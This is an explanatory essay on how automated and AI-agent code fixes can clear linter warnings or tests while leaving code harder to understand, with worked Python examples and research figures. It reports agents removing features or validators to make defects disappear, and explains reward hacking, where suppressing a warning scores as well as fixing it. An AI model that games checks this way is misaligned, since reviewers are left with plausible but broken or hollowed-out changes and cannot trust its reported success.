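# When automated fixes clear a warning but make code harder to understand

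## What counts as a fix, and what makes code legible?

Software projects use automated tools to find defects in code and, increasingly, to repair them. A *fix* is a change to existing code that a person or program makes to remove a defect or a warning. A *flagged issue* is any problem a tool reports, such as a warning, a failing test or a missed speed target. People usually judge a repair tool by how many flagged issues it clears, because that is easy to count. But somebody also has to read the result to decide whether to accept it, and later to change it. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) cites studies in which developers spent between 58% and 70% of their time trying to understand code. *Legibility* is how easily and correctly a person can work out what code, or a change to it, does and whether it is right. A fix that clears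 a flagged issue can make the code more or less legible.

### From warning to accepted change

Here is a short Python function that counts overdue invoices:

```python
def count_overdue(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if not invoice.paid:
            if invoice.due < today:
                total += 1
    return total
```

The function loops through a list of invoices and counts those that are unpaid and past due. It works, but a linter may still flag it.

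A *linter*, or static analyser, is a program that inspects code without running it and reports places that break its rules. Pylint, a linter for Python, checks for errors, enforces a coding standard and can suggest ways to restructure the code. Ruff, another Python linter, has a rule against an `if` that merely wraps a second `if`. The company behind Ruff gives its reason in Astral's *collapsible-if (SIM102)*: nesting deepens the indentation and makes code harder to read, so the programmer should join the two conditions with `and`. The change looks like this:

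```diff
     for invoice in invoices:
-        if not invoice.paid:
-            if invoice.due < today:
-                total += 1
+        if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
+            total += 1
     return total
```

This kind of listing is a *diff*. A minus sign marks a removed line, a plus sign marks an added line, and a few unchanged lines around them show where the edit is in the file.

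The edit is also a *refactoring*, which the programmer Martin Fowler, in a book on the subject, defines as a change that makes software "easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behavior". A machine can partly check that the behaviour stayed the same, but whether the code became easier to understand is much harder to check automatically.

The usual check on behaviour is a *test suite*, which Python's documentation describes as a collection of test cases, each checking for a specific response to a particular set of inputs. Both versions of the invoice function would pass a test that supplies one paid invoice, one unpaid invoice due last week and one unpaid invoice due next month, and checks that the answer is 1.

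The programmer then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared codebase. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers can see a description and discussion, the results of automated checks, and the diff, on which they can comment line by line. Once the change has passed the required checks and reviews, someone merges it.

A *coding agent* can now do most of this. It is a language model that edits files and runs tools and tests in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to one such agent, describes three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a loop started by a user's request stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Passing tests and a clean linter report are the most readily available evidence for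 that judgement. Agents already produce changes in bulk. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) draws its material from the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents created across more than 61,000 repositories.

### Working code, clean reports and understanding

A fix can alter whether the code works, what tools report about it, and how well people understand it. Merging the two `if` statements kept the function working, cleared the warning, and probably made the code a little easier for most readers to understand. But if the original function were slightly different, a fix could improve one of these things and worsen another.

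| Edit to the original function | Does it work? | What tools report | How easy is it to understand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the two conditions with `and` | Yes | Warning gone | Probably a little easier |
| Add a comment telling Ruff to ignore the rule | Yes | Warning gone | About the same |
| Rename `invoice` to `x` and `total` to `n` | Yes | Warning remains | Harder |
| Replace `<` with `<=` | No, it now counts invoices due today | Warning remains, tests pass | About the same |

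The comment in the second row is a *suppression*, an instruction that silences the analyser without changing the code. The fix in the last row introduces a bug that the test above cannot catch, because none of the test's three invoices is due today. Automated repair researchers call a fix that passes the available tests a *plausible patch*, whether or not it is correct.

Clearing a warning can break a program. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* gives the example of a rule against `list(...)[0]`, which is slow because Python builds an entire list just to get the first item. Ruff can replace it with `next(iter(...))`. In Astral's demonstration on a range of about 100 million numbers, this cuts the time from 1.69 seconds to 70.8 billionths of a second. On an empty collection, however, the old code raises an `IndexError` and the new code raises a `StopIteration`, so a program written to handle only the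 first may crash.

Astral therefore labels this fix "unsafe", and Ruff applies only safe fixes by default. The unsafe label also covers fixes that delete comments. Deleting an explanatory comment won't make any test fail, so it harms only the people who read the code.

Warnings also differ in kind. In Ruff's preview classification, "correctness" rules catch code that is outright wrong, "complexity" rules catch code that could be simpler or more readable, and "performance" rules catch code that could run faster without becoming much less readable. Astral, Ruff's developer, advises users to think twice before suppressing a correctness warning but to feel comfortable suppressing milder ones. A count of cleared warnings combines all of these, so a tool can raise its score either by fixing crashes or by making stylistic changes.

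### Readability and understandability

Researchers measure how well people understand code in two ways. *Readability* is people's judgement of how easy the code is to read. *Understandability* is how correctly and quickly they answer questions about what it does. According to De Silva and colleagues, readability mainly concerns how easily someone can process the text and syntax, while comprehension also requires reasoning about meaning and building a mental model of the code's behaviour.

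The two older experiments that they reanalyse approach this differently. Buse and Weimer asked 121 computer science students to rate 100 short Java snippets on a five-point scale. They had simplified the snippets to remove surrounding context and algorithmic difficulty, so the ratings mostly reflect the surface of the code. Scalabrino and colleagues used 50 complete Java methods, averaging about 38 lines, and showed each to eight or nine people from a pool of 50 students and 13 professionals. Each participant said whether they understood the method and was then asked three questions about its behaviour and output.

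In that second experiment, people reported understanding the method in 304 of 440 readings, but they answered all three questions correctly in only 77. Even counting readings with at least two correct answers, the number rises only to 215. On this evidence, a reader's sense of having understood some code is a poor guide to whether they did. The invoice function with `<=` shows how this can happen, since it reads as smoothly as the correct version.

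### The finished code and the change

A reviewer has to understand both what the code does and what the diff changes, while someone who opens the file next year sees only the finished function. The change can be much harder or easier to understand than the code.

Even in the small diff above, the line `total += 1` appears once as removed and once as added, although only its indentation has changed. The reviewer has to compare the two copies to be sure. Now suppose that a coding agent, asked only to clear the warning, replaces the whole body of the function with this:

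```python
    return sum(1 for i in invoices if not i.paid and i.due < today)
```

Many Python programmers would be happy with that line, but as a fix for this warning it is harder to review. It replaces every line of the old body, so the reviewer must check from scratch that the new one gives the same answers. *Over-editing* means changing more code than a correct fix requires.

A change that is easy to review can also make code harder to understand. Adding a seventh condition to an `if` that already has six produces a one-line diff that a reviewer can check in a moment, but it leaves the next reader with a worse function. GitHub lets programmers split a large change into a chain of smaller pull requests that people review separately. This makes the change easier to review but does little to make the code easier to understand, because the final code is the same.

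### Two ways to count complexity

Collecting ratings and answers to comprehension questions from people is slow and expensive, so tools use scores computed from the code itself. Two of these scores recur throughout the research on fixes.

The older measure is *cyclomatic complexity*, roughly the number of independent paths through a function. In *A Complexity Measure*, McCabe (1976) wanted a better way to keep program modules manageable than the page and line limits companies then used. McCabe pointed out that a 50-line program of 25 consecutive IF-THEN constructs could have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths. Because counting every path was impractical, and a loop can make the number infinite, McCabe counted only a basic set of paths from which one can build all the others.

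To get the number, draw the function as a graph. Each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one node to another. For a graph with *e* edges, *n* nodes and *p* separate pieces, the complexity is

*v* = *e* − *n* + 2*p*

A single function is one piece, so *p* is 1. The original invoice function has six nodes: the line that sets `total` to zero, the loop's test for another invoice, the outer `if`, the inner `if`, the line that adds one, and the `return`. Eight edges connect them, which gives 8 − 6 + 2 = 4.

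McCabe showed that you can get the same answer without drawing the graph, by adding one to the number of decisions. The function makes three decisions (one loop and two `if`s), so the result is again 4. McCabe reported using an upper limit of 10 per module, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", and making an exception for long lists of independent cases. Linters now use this score to issue warnings. The rule in Astral's *complex-structure (C901)* computes the score the same way and flags functions that score high.

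Campbell introduced *cognitive complexity* for the code-analysis company SonarSource in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*. Campbell argues that cyclomatic complexity is a good guide to how many tests a function needs but a poor guide to how hard it is to maintain. To show this, Campbell compares two functions that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The first adds up prime numbers, using a loop inside a loop, an `if` inside that, and a jump back to the outer loop. The second takes a number and returns "one", "a couple", "a few" or "lots". The first has a cognitive complexity of 7, and the second has a cognitive complexity of 1.

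The full rules appear in Campbell (2021), in *Cognitive Complexity*:

- Each loop, `if`, `switch` (a list of cases for one value) or error-handling `catch` adds one point, plus one more for every level of nesting around it.
- `else` and `else if` add one point with no surcharge for nesting, on the reasoning that the reader already paid that cost at the `if`.
- A run of the same logical operator adds one point however long it is, so `a and b and c` costs one. Switching between `and` and `or` starts a new run.
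- A jump to a label adds one point, and so does each function in a cycle of functions that call themselves or one another.
- Early returns add nothing, nor does the function itself, nor do shorthand forms that condense several lines readably into one.

Here are both scores on the original function:

```python
def count_overdue(invoices, today):   # cyclomatic +1
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:          # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +1
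        if not invoice.paid:          # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +2
            if invoice.due < today:   # cyclomatic +1   cognitive +3
                total += 1
    return total                      # total 4         total 6
```

The cognitive total is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 because the outer `if` is nested one level deep and the inner `if` two. If the loop and the two `if`s followed one another instead, cyclomatic complexity would still be 4, but cognitive complexity would drop to 3.

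Merging the conditions, as Ruff recommends, lowers the cognitive score from 6 to 4: one point for the loop, two for the remaining `if` and one for the `and`. Whether it also lowers the cyclomatic score depends on how the tool counts decisions. The score stays at 4 if the tool counts each condition in a compound test separately, as McCabe did, but falls to 3 if it counts every `if` as a single decision.

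Both scores measure only control flow, not names, so the version with `x` and `n` scores the same as the original. De Silva and colleagues note that many metrics of this general kind correlate poorly with human comprehension.

### When the score becomes the goal

Campbell expected programmers to respond to the new score: "if we measure it, you will try to improve it". The rules are meant to ensure that the easiest way to lower the score also improves the code. This concern matters more with language models, because developers can train a model directly on a score.

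In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an attempt, such as an edit to a file, and a program or a person scores it. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at whatever the score measures.

The *reward* is that score. For a coding model, it might be the share of tests that pass or the number of warnings that disappear. Both take little computation to measure and need no human reader. Anything the reward leaves out, such as whether a reviewer can follow the edit, has no direct influence on training.

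*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. If the reward is one point per cleared warning, a suppression comment earns as much as a careful rewrite and takes less work. This doesn't require intent to deceive, and people with quotas do the same thing.

Linters have rules about nesting because someone thought nested code was hard to read, and following such a rule probably helps with the invoice function. It is still an open question when clearing a warning makes code harder to understand.

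## How can a change clear a warning and leave the code harder to understand?

The quickest way to clear a warning is to stop the tool from reporting it. Programmers can do this with a suppression comment, a cast that switches off type checking, or an exception handler that catches everything. Other fixes change the flagged code by splitting it, merging it, deleting it or making it faster, and these can also make the code harder to understand.

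### Silencing the tool

Suppose Pylint reports that a function never uses one of its arguments:

```diff
-def load_rates(path, region):
+def load_rates(path, region):  # pylint: disable=unused-argument
     return read_csv(path)
```

The warning is gone, but someone who calls `load_rates("rates.csv", "EU")` still gets the rates for every region. The unused argument was a clue to this bug, and the suppression comment makes it look deliberate. But if a framework calls every loader with two arguments, the function has to accept the second even if it doesn't use it, and suppressing the warning is right. The comment looks the same in both cases, so a reader has to find out whether the unused argument is a bug.

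A cast can do more harm, because it puts a false statement into the code. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, has a type called `any` that turns the checking off:

```diff
-const due: Date = invoice.due;          // error: a string is not a Date
+const due: Date = invoice.due as any;
```

Anyone reading the line will believe that `due` is a date, but it still holds a string when the program runs, so a later call to `due.getTime()` will crash.

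A catch-all exception handler clears a failing test or a crash report:

```diff
-rate = float(row["tax_rate"])
+try:
+    rate = float(row["tax_rate"])
+except Exception:
+    rate = 0.0
```

Perhaps the programmer wanted to allow for blank cells. The handler also catches a missing column, a misspelt column name and a value such as "20%", and in each case the program charges no tax. The reader can't tell which of these failures the author expected. (Language models also add defensive code that nobody asked for, which is a form of over-editing.)

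*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted suppression comments in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint. It found 7,357 in about 6.7 million lines of code, or roughly one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none, while one, salt, had 3,200. For Java and JavaScript, the study used 46 student projects and counted a warning as suppressed if the students had left it in place and justified it in a report.

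| Kind of warning | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention violation | 35.5% | 86.9% | 8.4% |
| Exception type too broad | 18.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unused element | 13.9% | 11.5% | 0.6% |
| Runtime error or bug | 10.4% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Undefined element | 10.3% | 0% | 53.1% |
| Code complexity | 6.1% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Redundant construct | 2.7% | 1.6% | 28.5% |
| Security vulnerability | 0.5% | 0% | 7.8% |
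| Other | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of suppressions | 7,357 | 61 | 179 |

Most of these suppressions hide little that matters, since naming and style rules top the Python and Java lists. The second row of the Python column is more worrying because it covers cases where somebody suppressed Pylint's warning about a catch-all exception handler.

Many suppressions are legitimate. Hu and colleagues studied the reasons for them using commit histories, developers' replies and the students' reports. The most common reason, in 34.4% of cases, was that the analyser was wrong. One analyser could not parse JavaScript's `async` and `await` keywords and reported necessary error handling as unnecessary. Another 21.1% came from poor configuration. By default, the students' review platform flagged functions whose cyclomatic complexity exceeded 4, although McCabe's limit is 10. In 26.8% of cases, the developers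 agreed that the warning was accurate but decided against the fix. Some kept `{poster: poster, date: today, comment: comment}` when the linter suggested `{poster, date: today, comment}`, because the longer form is more consistent, and the fix would have made the code less legible.

Suppressions also become outdated. In ten of the Python projects that Hu and colleagues studied more closely, 50.8% of suppressions no longer hid any warning, so they cluttered the code and suggested problems that weren't there. Other suppressions came to hide more than the developers who added them intended. One at the top of a test file first covered three warnings and later covered 56 more, all at least 264 lines further down. Hu and colleagues confirmed 59 such cases. In 36 of them, one person edited the file when the suppression was added and a different person edited it when the suppression began hiding extra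 warnings.

Designers of coding agents have started to write rules for when to suppress a warning. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* (2025) decides whether a warning is real, then fixes it if it is and suppresses it if it isn't. It is instructed to prefer a comment that silences one line over an annotation on a whole class, because the annotation could hide warnings in code that nobody has written yet. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add types to old JavaScript projects. When they can't resolve a type error without changing what the program does, they suppress it and either mark it as a bug for a person to look at or explain why the pattern is valid, an explanation missing from the `load_rates` example.

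Some uses of unchecked types are also legitimate. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) reports that TypeScript's definitions of two standard helper types, `Parameters` and `ReturnType`, require programmers to write `any` where they might prefer something stricter. But of 16 declarations that the paper found to be safe without `any`, 11 included it anyway. A raw count of `any` would therefore mix forced uses with unnecessary ones. It is unclear whether coding agents suppress warnings or use unchecked types more often than people do, because counts for agent-written changes comparable to Hu and colleagues' work on human projects are hard to find.

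### Splitting a function to get under a threshold

Suppose a team's linter flags any function with a cognitive complexity above 5. The original invoice function, with its nested `if`s, scores 6. A programmer or an agent can clear the warning by moving the innermost `if` into a helper:

```python
def count_overdue(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:              # cognitive +1
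        if not invoice.paid:              # cognitive +2
            total = add_if_late(total, invoice, today)
    return total                          # total 3

def add_if_late(total, invoice, today):
    if invoice.due < today:               # cognitive +1
        total += 1
    return total                          # total 1
```

The two functions score 3 and 1, so the total has fallen from 6 to 4. All of the reduction comes from nesting. The innermost `if` added three points in the original function, but it adds only one in its own function because the nesting penalty restarts there.

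Cyclomatic complexity changes differently. The original function scored 4, and the new functions score 3 and 2, so the highest score fell but the total rose from 4 to 5. The total for any group of functions equals the number of decisions plus the number of functions, so each split adds one to the total.

The reader still has to follow the same three decisions, but now must also jump to another function, match three arguments to three parameters, and notice that the helper sometimes returns `total` unchanged. Someone who opens `add_if_late` on its own can't see that it only receives unpaid invoices, a fact that was one line away in the original.

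A different split does help:

```python
def is_overdue(invoice, today):
    return not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today

def count_overdue(invoices, today):
    total = 0
    for invoice in invoices:
        if is_overdue(invoice, today):
            total += 1
    return total
```

"Overdue" is a real concept in the business. A reader who trusts the name can understand `count_overdue` without opening the helper, and a programmer can reuse the helper to send reminders. Yet this version has the same scores as the bad split. Cognitive complexity is 3 for `count_overdue` and 1 for `is_overdue`, and cyclomatic complexity is 3 and 2 if the tool counts the `and` as a decision. Feedback from either score therefore gives an agent no reason to choose `is_overdue`.

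Even a well-chosen split makes readers move between methods. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026), an eye-tracking study, compared code split into named methods with the same logic written in one place. On complex tasks, beginners generally needed less time, fewer attempts and less visual effort with the split versions. On simple tasks the advantage shrank or reversed, which the paper attributes to the effort of navigating between methods. The invoice function is very simple, so only a good split would be worth making.

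One can put a number on what a split asks of the reader by counting the values that cross the cut. SinewSlim, a tool that Sagenschneider (2026), in *What extraction cannot slim, and whether function injection can*, uses to find ways of shortening Java methods, prices each new piece as

cost = inputs + outputs + 1

where the 1 is for the piece's name and the call to it, and outputs count triple if there are two or more. `add_if_late` takes three values and returns one, so it costs 5. SinewSlim cuts only between whole statements and wouldn't find `is_overdue`, but the same arithmetic gives that helper 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. This measure does separate the two splits, if only by a point. It still takes no account of whether the name means anything.

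Some functions can't be split cleanly. Sagenschneider scanned 580 Java repositories and found 168,466 methods of 26 lines or more. For 22.9% of them, SinewSlim could find no set of cuts that brought every piece down to 25 lines while giving each piece one exit, one output and at most five parameters. The paper's example is a 32-line method that checks an order for a series of problems and returns a message as soon as it finds one. Many readers would find such a flat list easy to follow, and Campbell's cognitive score adds nothing for early returns. But a return statement inside an extracted piece ends only that piece, so a programmer who splits the method to meet a length limit must make the piece return a flag for the caller to test. Sagenschneider studied these methods as a possible use for his own framework, which handles early returns differently, but his approach worked for fewer of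 them than he had predicted when he registered the study.

### Letting an optimiser choose the cuts

Several researchers have automated the whole process, treating complexity reduction as a search for the best set of extractions. In the workshop talk *Automatizing Software Cognitive Complexity Reduction*, Saborido (2022) presented a tool that tried sequences of extractions on 1,050 complexity issues in ten Java projects. It resolved 78% of them, sometimes with a sequence of up to 30 extractions. The slides listed how to name the extracted methods as an open question, so the tool could bring a method under the limit before anyone had decided what each new method was for.

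Saborido, Ferrer and Chicano (2024), in *Automatizing Software Cognitive Complexity Reduction through Integer Linear Programming*, then recast the task as a problem for standard optimisation software. Novoa-Hurtado, Saborido and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Integer Linear Programming approach for Automatic Software Cognitive Complexity Reduction*, extended the method and set out the arithmetic. For each run of statements that could become a method, the program calculates how many points the original would lose and how many the new method would score. When the run comes straight out of the original method, the two differ by the nesting penalty:

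points removed = score of the new method + (depth × number of structures that pay for nesting)

The innermost `if` of the invoice function is at depth 2, and there is one such structure, which gives 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. In Novoa-Hurtado and colleagues' example, a method that routes network packets, extracting an `if` at depth 2 also removes three points and creates a method that scores one.

The routing method scores 20, above the limit of 15 that SonarSource suggests. Nine of those points are for the loops, branches and tests themselves, and 11 are for nesting, which is the only part extraction can reduce. The method has 23 usable extractions and therefore up to 8,388,607 combinations, which is why the researchers want a machine to choose. One of the best solutions turns it into three methods that score 2, 5 and 4, each seven or eight lines long. The total drops from 20 to 11, although every loop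 and test is still there. The three methods form a chain of calls, which a reader now has to follow to understand the whole routine.

The 2024 version used as few extractions as possible. The researchers surveyed 36 professional developers, who confirmed that its solutions sometimes did not do enough for comprehension and said they wanted the resulting methods to be more even in length and complexity. The 2026 version therefore adds evenness as a goal. This is sensible, but none of its measures shows whether a piece corresponds to an idea that a reader would recognise. Naming the pieces is still future work. Novoa-Hurtado and colleagues cite research in which names proposed by language models proved highly acceptable, so a model could help if there is a concept to name.

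Evaluations of extraction tools often report only the scores. *Supporting single responsibility through automated extract method refactoring* (2023) reports that cyclomatic complexity fell in both the remaining method and the extracted one in 73% of its tool's refactorings. This is largely because splitting a method leaves each part with only some of the original decisions. `add_if_late` would count as a success by the same standard.

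### Merging duplicates into an abstract helper

Analysers also flag duplicated code, for a good reason: a programmer who corrects one copy may forget the other. The usual fix is to put the shared lines into one function. Here are two functions with a line in common:

```python
def invoice_total(invoice):
    subtotal = sum(line.price for line in invoice.lines)
    return subtotal + SHIPPING

def refund_total(refund):
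    subtotal = sum(line.price for line in refund.lines)
    return subtotal - RESTOCKING_FEE
```

And here they are after a merge:

```python
def document_total(doc, adjustment, sign):
    return sum(line.price for line in doc.lines) + sign * adjustment

def invoice_total(invoice):
    return document_total(invoice, SHIPPING, 1)

def refund_total(refund):
    return document_total(refund, RESTOCKING_FEE, -1)
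```

The duplication has gone, and each function is shorter. But anyone who knows what a restocking fee is could understand the original `refund_total`, whereas readers of the new one must look up what `-1` does. "Document", "adjustment" and "sign" are terms invented to cover two unrelated cases. If the shop later waives the fee for damaged goods, the programmer must either undo the merge or give `document_total` a fourth parameter that means nothing for invoices.

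Merging duplicate code is a good idea when the copies express one rule that must stay the same everywhere, such as how to round tax. But code can also match by coincidence, and a duplicate detector flags both cases because it compares only text or structure. OpenAI's GPT-4o has shown a tendency to over-abstract when tidying code.

### Deleting the code that triggers the warning

Code that no longer exists can't break a rule. Suppose a project forbids its data definitions from importing anything from its services, and a new check on currencies does so:

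```diff
-from services.currency import is_supported
-
 class InvoiceSchema(Schema):
     currency: str
-
-    @validator("currency")
-    def check_currency(cls, value):
-        if not is_supported(value):
-            raise ValueError("unsupported currency")
-        return value
```

A proper fix would move the check to a place where the rule allows it. Deleting the check also clears the violation, and the remaining code is shorter and easier to read, so a readability score would probably go up. But nobody reading the class can then tell that the author meant to reject unsupported currencies.

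*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often coding agents clear defects by removing the new feature that contains them. Wynter planted 31 defects, most of them breaches of project rules, in 25 pull requests across ten open-source projects, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to review each pull request and fix any problems. Three models each tried every pull request five times. The largest, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the feature in 44 of its 125 runs, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. The medium-sized model did so in 31 runs and the smallest in 13. The largest model's success rate was 80% when every run that got rid of the defects was counted, but 45% when only repairs that kept the new files were counted.

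The agents still removed the feature when a commercial checker listed the exact rules they had broken. Without a further check for deleted files, the largest model did so in 17 runs, the middle one in 29 and the smallest in 19. Across the whole study, Wynter also found 21 Python repairs that kept the file but dropped the behaviour by deleting a validator much like the one above. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is a reason to be cautious about how well it performed, but less so about what the agents did without it. The agents also could not compile the code or run tests, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Repair tools that predate language models also deleted code to pass tests.

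### Rewriting for speed

The standard remedies for a missed speed target all give the reader more to keep track of. Caching stores an answer so that the program needn't work it out again:

```diff
+_counts = {}
+
 def count_overdue(invoices, today):
+    key = (id(invoices), today)
+    if key in _counts:
+        return _counts[key]
     total = 0
     for invoice in invoices:
         if not invoice.paid and invoice.due < today:
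             total += 1
+    _counts[key] = total
     return total
```

`id(invoices)` identifies the list but doesn't depend on its contents. If a customer pays at noon, a call in the afternoon will return the morning's count. A test that calls the function once will pass. A reader could judge the original function by reading it alone, but now they also need to know which other parts of the program change the list, and when.

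Unrolling a loop means doing several steps per round to save on overhead:

```python
# before
for x in values:
    total += x

# after
n = len(values) - len(values) % 4
for i in range(0, n, 4):
    total += values[i] + values[i+1] + values[i+2] + values[i+3]
for i in range(n, len(values)):
    total += values[i]
```

The code's purpose was obvious, but readers now have to work it out, along with why there is a second loop. With decimal numbers, the new order of addition can also change the last digits of the result. Special cases also make code harder to understand. If a change adds a fast branch for lists with one item, the reader has to check that both branches give the same answer.

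Optimisation can still be worthwhile, since a program that is too slow may be useless, but reviewers often can't see how much speed they are getting in return for code that is harder to understand. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,262 performance issues that six coding agents had fixed in 582 repositories. Only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark. The researchers examined 30 merged fixes and found that, by the study's criterion, 18 delivered the claimed speed-up, three fell short of it, and nine showed no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover, as the cached invoice count does.

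Those figures concern speed and behaviour. There are few good measurements of how readable code was before and after an optimiser rewrote it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving code written by language models and found that only 70 measured any quality other than the one the technique was meant to improve. The examples above show how a rewrite for speed can make code harder to read, but there is little evidence on how often this happens.

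### What a rule can't see

A linter rule matches a local pattern, like an `if` that contains only another `if`, or an import from a forbidden package. Whether a change helps the reader usually depends on facts outside the pattern, such as what "overdue" means to the business, whether two formulas match by coincidence, or what else modifies a list. Two edits can remove the same pattern but differ completely in those respects, as `add_if_late` and `is_overdue` do.

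In Wynter's experiment, when a planted defect was visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function with old calls left behind, each model working alone repaired it in at least 14 of 15 runs. When the defect broke an architectural rule of the project, the models repaired it in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. Together, nine free analysis tools with standard settings detected only 8 of the 31 defects. Such project rules are often written only in a guide for contributors, or not written down at all.

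A list of warnings can also lead a model to change code that already worked. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models short programs that passed all their tests, along with a linter's warnings about them. Only 68.3% of the programs rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini still passed. In those programs, the model cleared 90.4% of the warnings, after subtracting any new ones it introduced. When the researchers asked for the same clean-up without listing the warnings, 95.4% of programs passed, but the share of warnings cleared fell to 45.4%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the list shows a model where to edit but also adds pressure to alter working code. They did not measure maintainability.

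An experiment in Kadam's review comes closer to measuring legibility. Kadam fed an analyser's warnings back to four models so that they could revise their code, and compared this with a simple baseline of sampling several answers and keeping the one a ranking program placed highest. The feedback loop clearly beat the baseline only on the analyser's own count of issues. An *LLM judge*, a language model that rates code in place of a person, gave the loop's code lower marks than the baseline's for every model, even though the loop's code had fewer warnings. Such a judge is no substitute for human readers.

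People can draw on context that the rule lacks. One developer who replied to Hu and colleagues had suppressed a naming warning on a function called `getvalue()` because an object in an external library uses that name for the same operation. Renaming the function would have cleared the warning but left readers with two names for one operation.

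## Can the legibility of code, and of a fix, be measured?

Nobody can ask readers about every piece of code, so researchers have trained models to predict how people would rate new code and answer questions about it. The models' scores are more reliable for some comparisons than for others, and few researchers have tried them on fixes.

### Models trained on ratings

Buse and Weimer built the first of these models from the student ratings they had collected for 100 Java snippets. The model represents each snippet as 25 numbers, such as the average line length and the number of names per line, and uses them to sort snippets into readable and unreadable. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model sorted 80% of snippets correctly and that its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with people's average ratings,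 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Long lines and large numbers of names, brackets and full stops lowered a snippet's score the most.

Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu (2011) fitted a much smaller model to the same ratings and sorted 83% correctly. It needs only three numbers:

*z* = 8.87 − 0.033*V* + 0.40*L* − 1.5*H*

*L* is the number of lines. *V* is Halstead's volume, *N* × log₂ *n*, where *N* is the number of tokens (names, keywords, numbers and symbols) and *n* is the number of different ones. *H* is the entropy of the tokens, which is high when few of them repeat. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) then turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1.

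The original invoice function, with its two nested `if`s, has 34 tokens, 23 of them different, on seven lines. Its volume is 34 × log₂ 23 = 153.8 and its entropy is 4.337, so

*z* = 8.870 − 5.075 + 2.800 − 6.506 = 0.089

and the score is 0.52, just above the midpoint. The researchers fitted the formula to Java, so the exact figure for a Python function means little, but the way it changes is instructive. Joining the two conditions with `and`, as Ruff recommends, lowers the score to 0.41, mainly because the function is now a line shorter. Renaming `invoice` to `x` and `total` to `n` leaves it at 0.52, because the formula counts names without regard to what they mean. Putting the two parameters on separate lines raises it to 0.62.

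Size also distorts the score. Pasting a second copy of the function below the first lowers the score from 0.52 to 0.10, although anyone who understood the first copy would understand the second. Holst and Dobslaw (2021) point out in *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* that Posnett and colleagues had themselves asked why joining two equally readable functions should make them less readable.

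Scalabrino and colleagues tried to take the words in code into account. They had nine students rate 200 complete Java methods, pooled the ratings with older ones, and built a model with 104 features, combining those of earlier models with new textual ones. The textual features include whether comments and names use the same vocabulary, how readable the comments are as prose, and how many meanings the words in the names have. The model classified 85% of snippets correctly. Mi and colleagues reached about the same figure with a neural network that learns its own features. Dorn had collected ratings from more than 5,000 people on 360 snippets in three programming languages, and used seven features, including visual ones such as alignment.

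These accuracies are less impressive than they sound. The task was to sort snippets into two classes, and a model can do that well but still rank snippets near the boundary badly. That ranking matters most here because a fix usually changes legibility only slightly.

### When the code is new or rewritten

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues tested four of the models on 120 short Java programs that ChatGPT had written and 390 programmers had rated. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the programmers' ratings. The programmers also agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any model could have done.

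Studies of rewritten code are more relevant to judging a fix. Holst and Dobslaw describe an experiment by Lucas and colleagues on 58 pieces of Java in which refactoring tools had replaced anonymous classes, which are wordy, with lambda expressions, which are short unnamed functions. People found the new version more readable in 51 of the 58 cases. Buse and Weimer's readability model scored the new version higher in 23 cases, and Posnett's model did so in 11. A team that used Posnett's model to approve these changes would have rejected most of the ones that people liked.

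In their own experiment, Holst and Dobslaw rewrote 42 methods of a network library in a "reactive" style, in which a chain of library calls replaces loops and error handlers. Average cyclomatic complexity fell by 75%, from 5.74 to 1.45, but Scalabrino's readability score also fell by 40% and Buse and Weimer's by 47%. Nobody asked readers which version they preferred, so it isn't clear which measure was right. The results diverged because the loops had moved into the library, where the complexity tool doesn't count them, while each call in the chain added a full stop and a pair of brackets, which lower the readability scores. Whether an agent is rewarded or penalised for such an edit could therefore depend on which score is used.

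Two other groups examined changes that programmers had said were improving the code. Pantiuchina and colleagues found that neither cyclomatic complexity nor the readability models adequately detected the improvements. Fakhoury and colleagues confirmed this, and found that some changes meant to improve readability lowered the score. Some of those programmers may have been wrong about their own work, but it's unlikely that most were.

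### Testing understanding

Scalabrino and colleagues asked people questions about 50 Java methods and recorded how long each person took. They compared the results with 121 measures of the code, its documentation and the reader, including cyclomatic complexity and their own readability score. None had more than a small correlation with understanding. With only 50 methods, the study could not estimate a modest correlation very precisely, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

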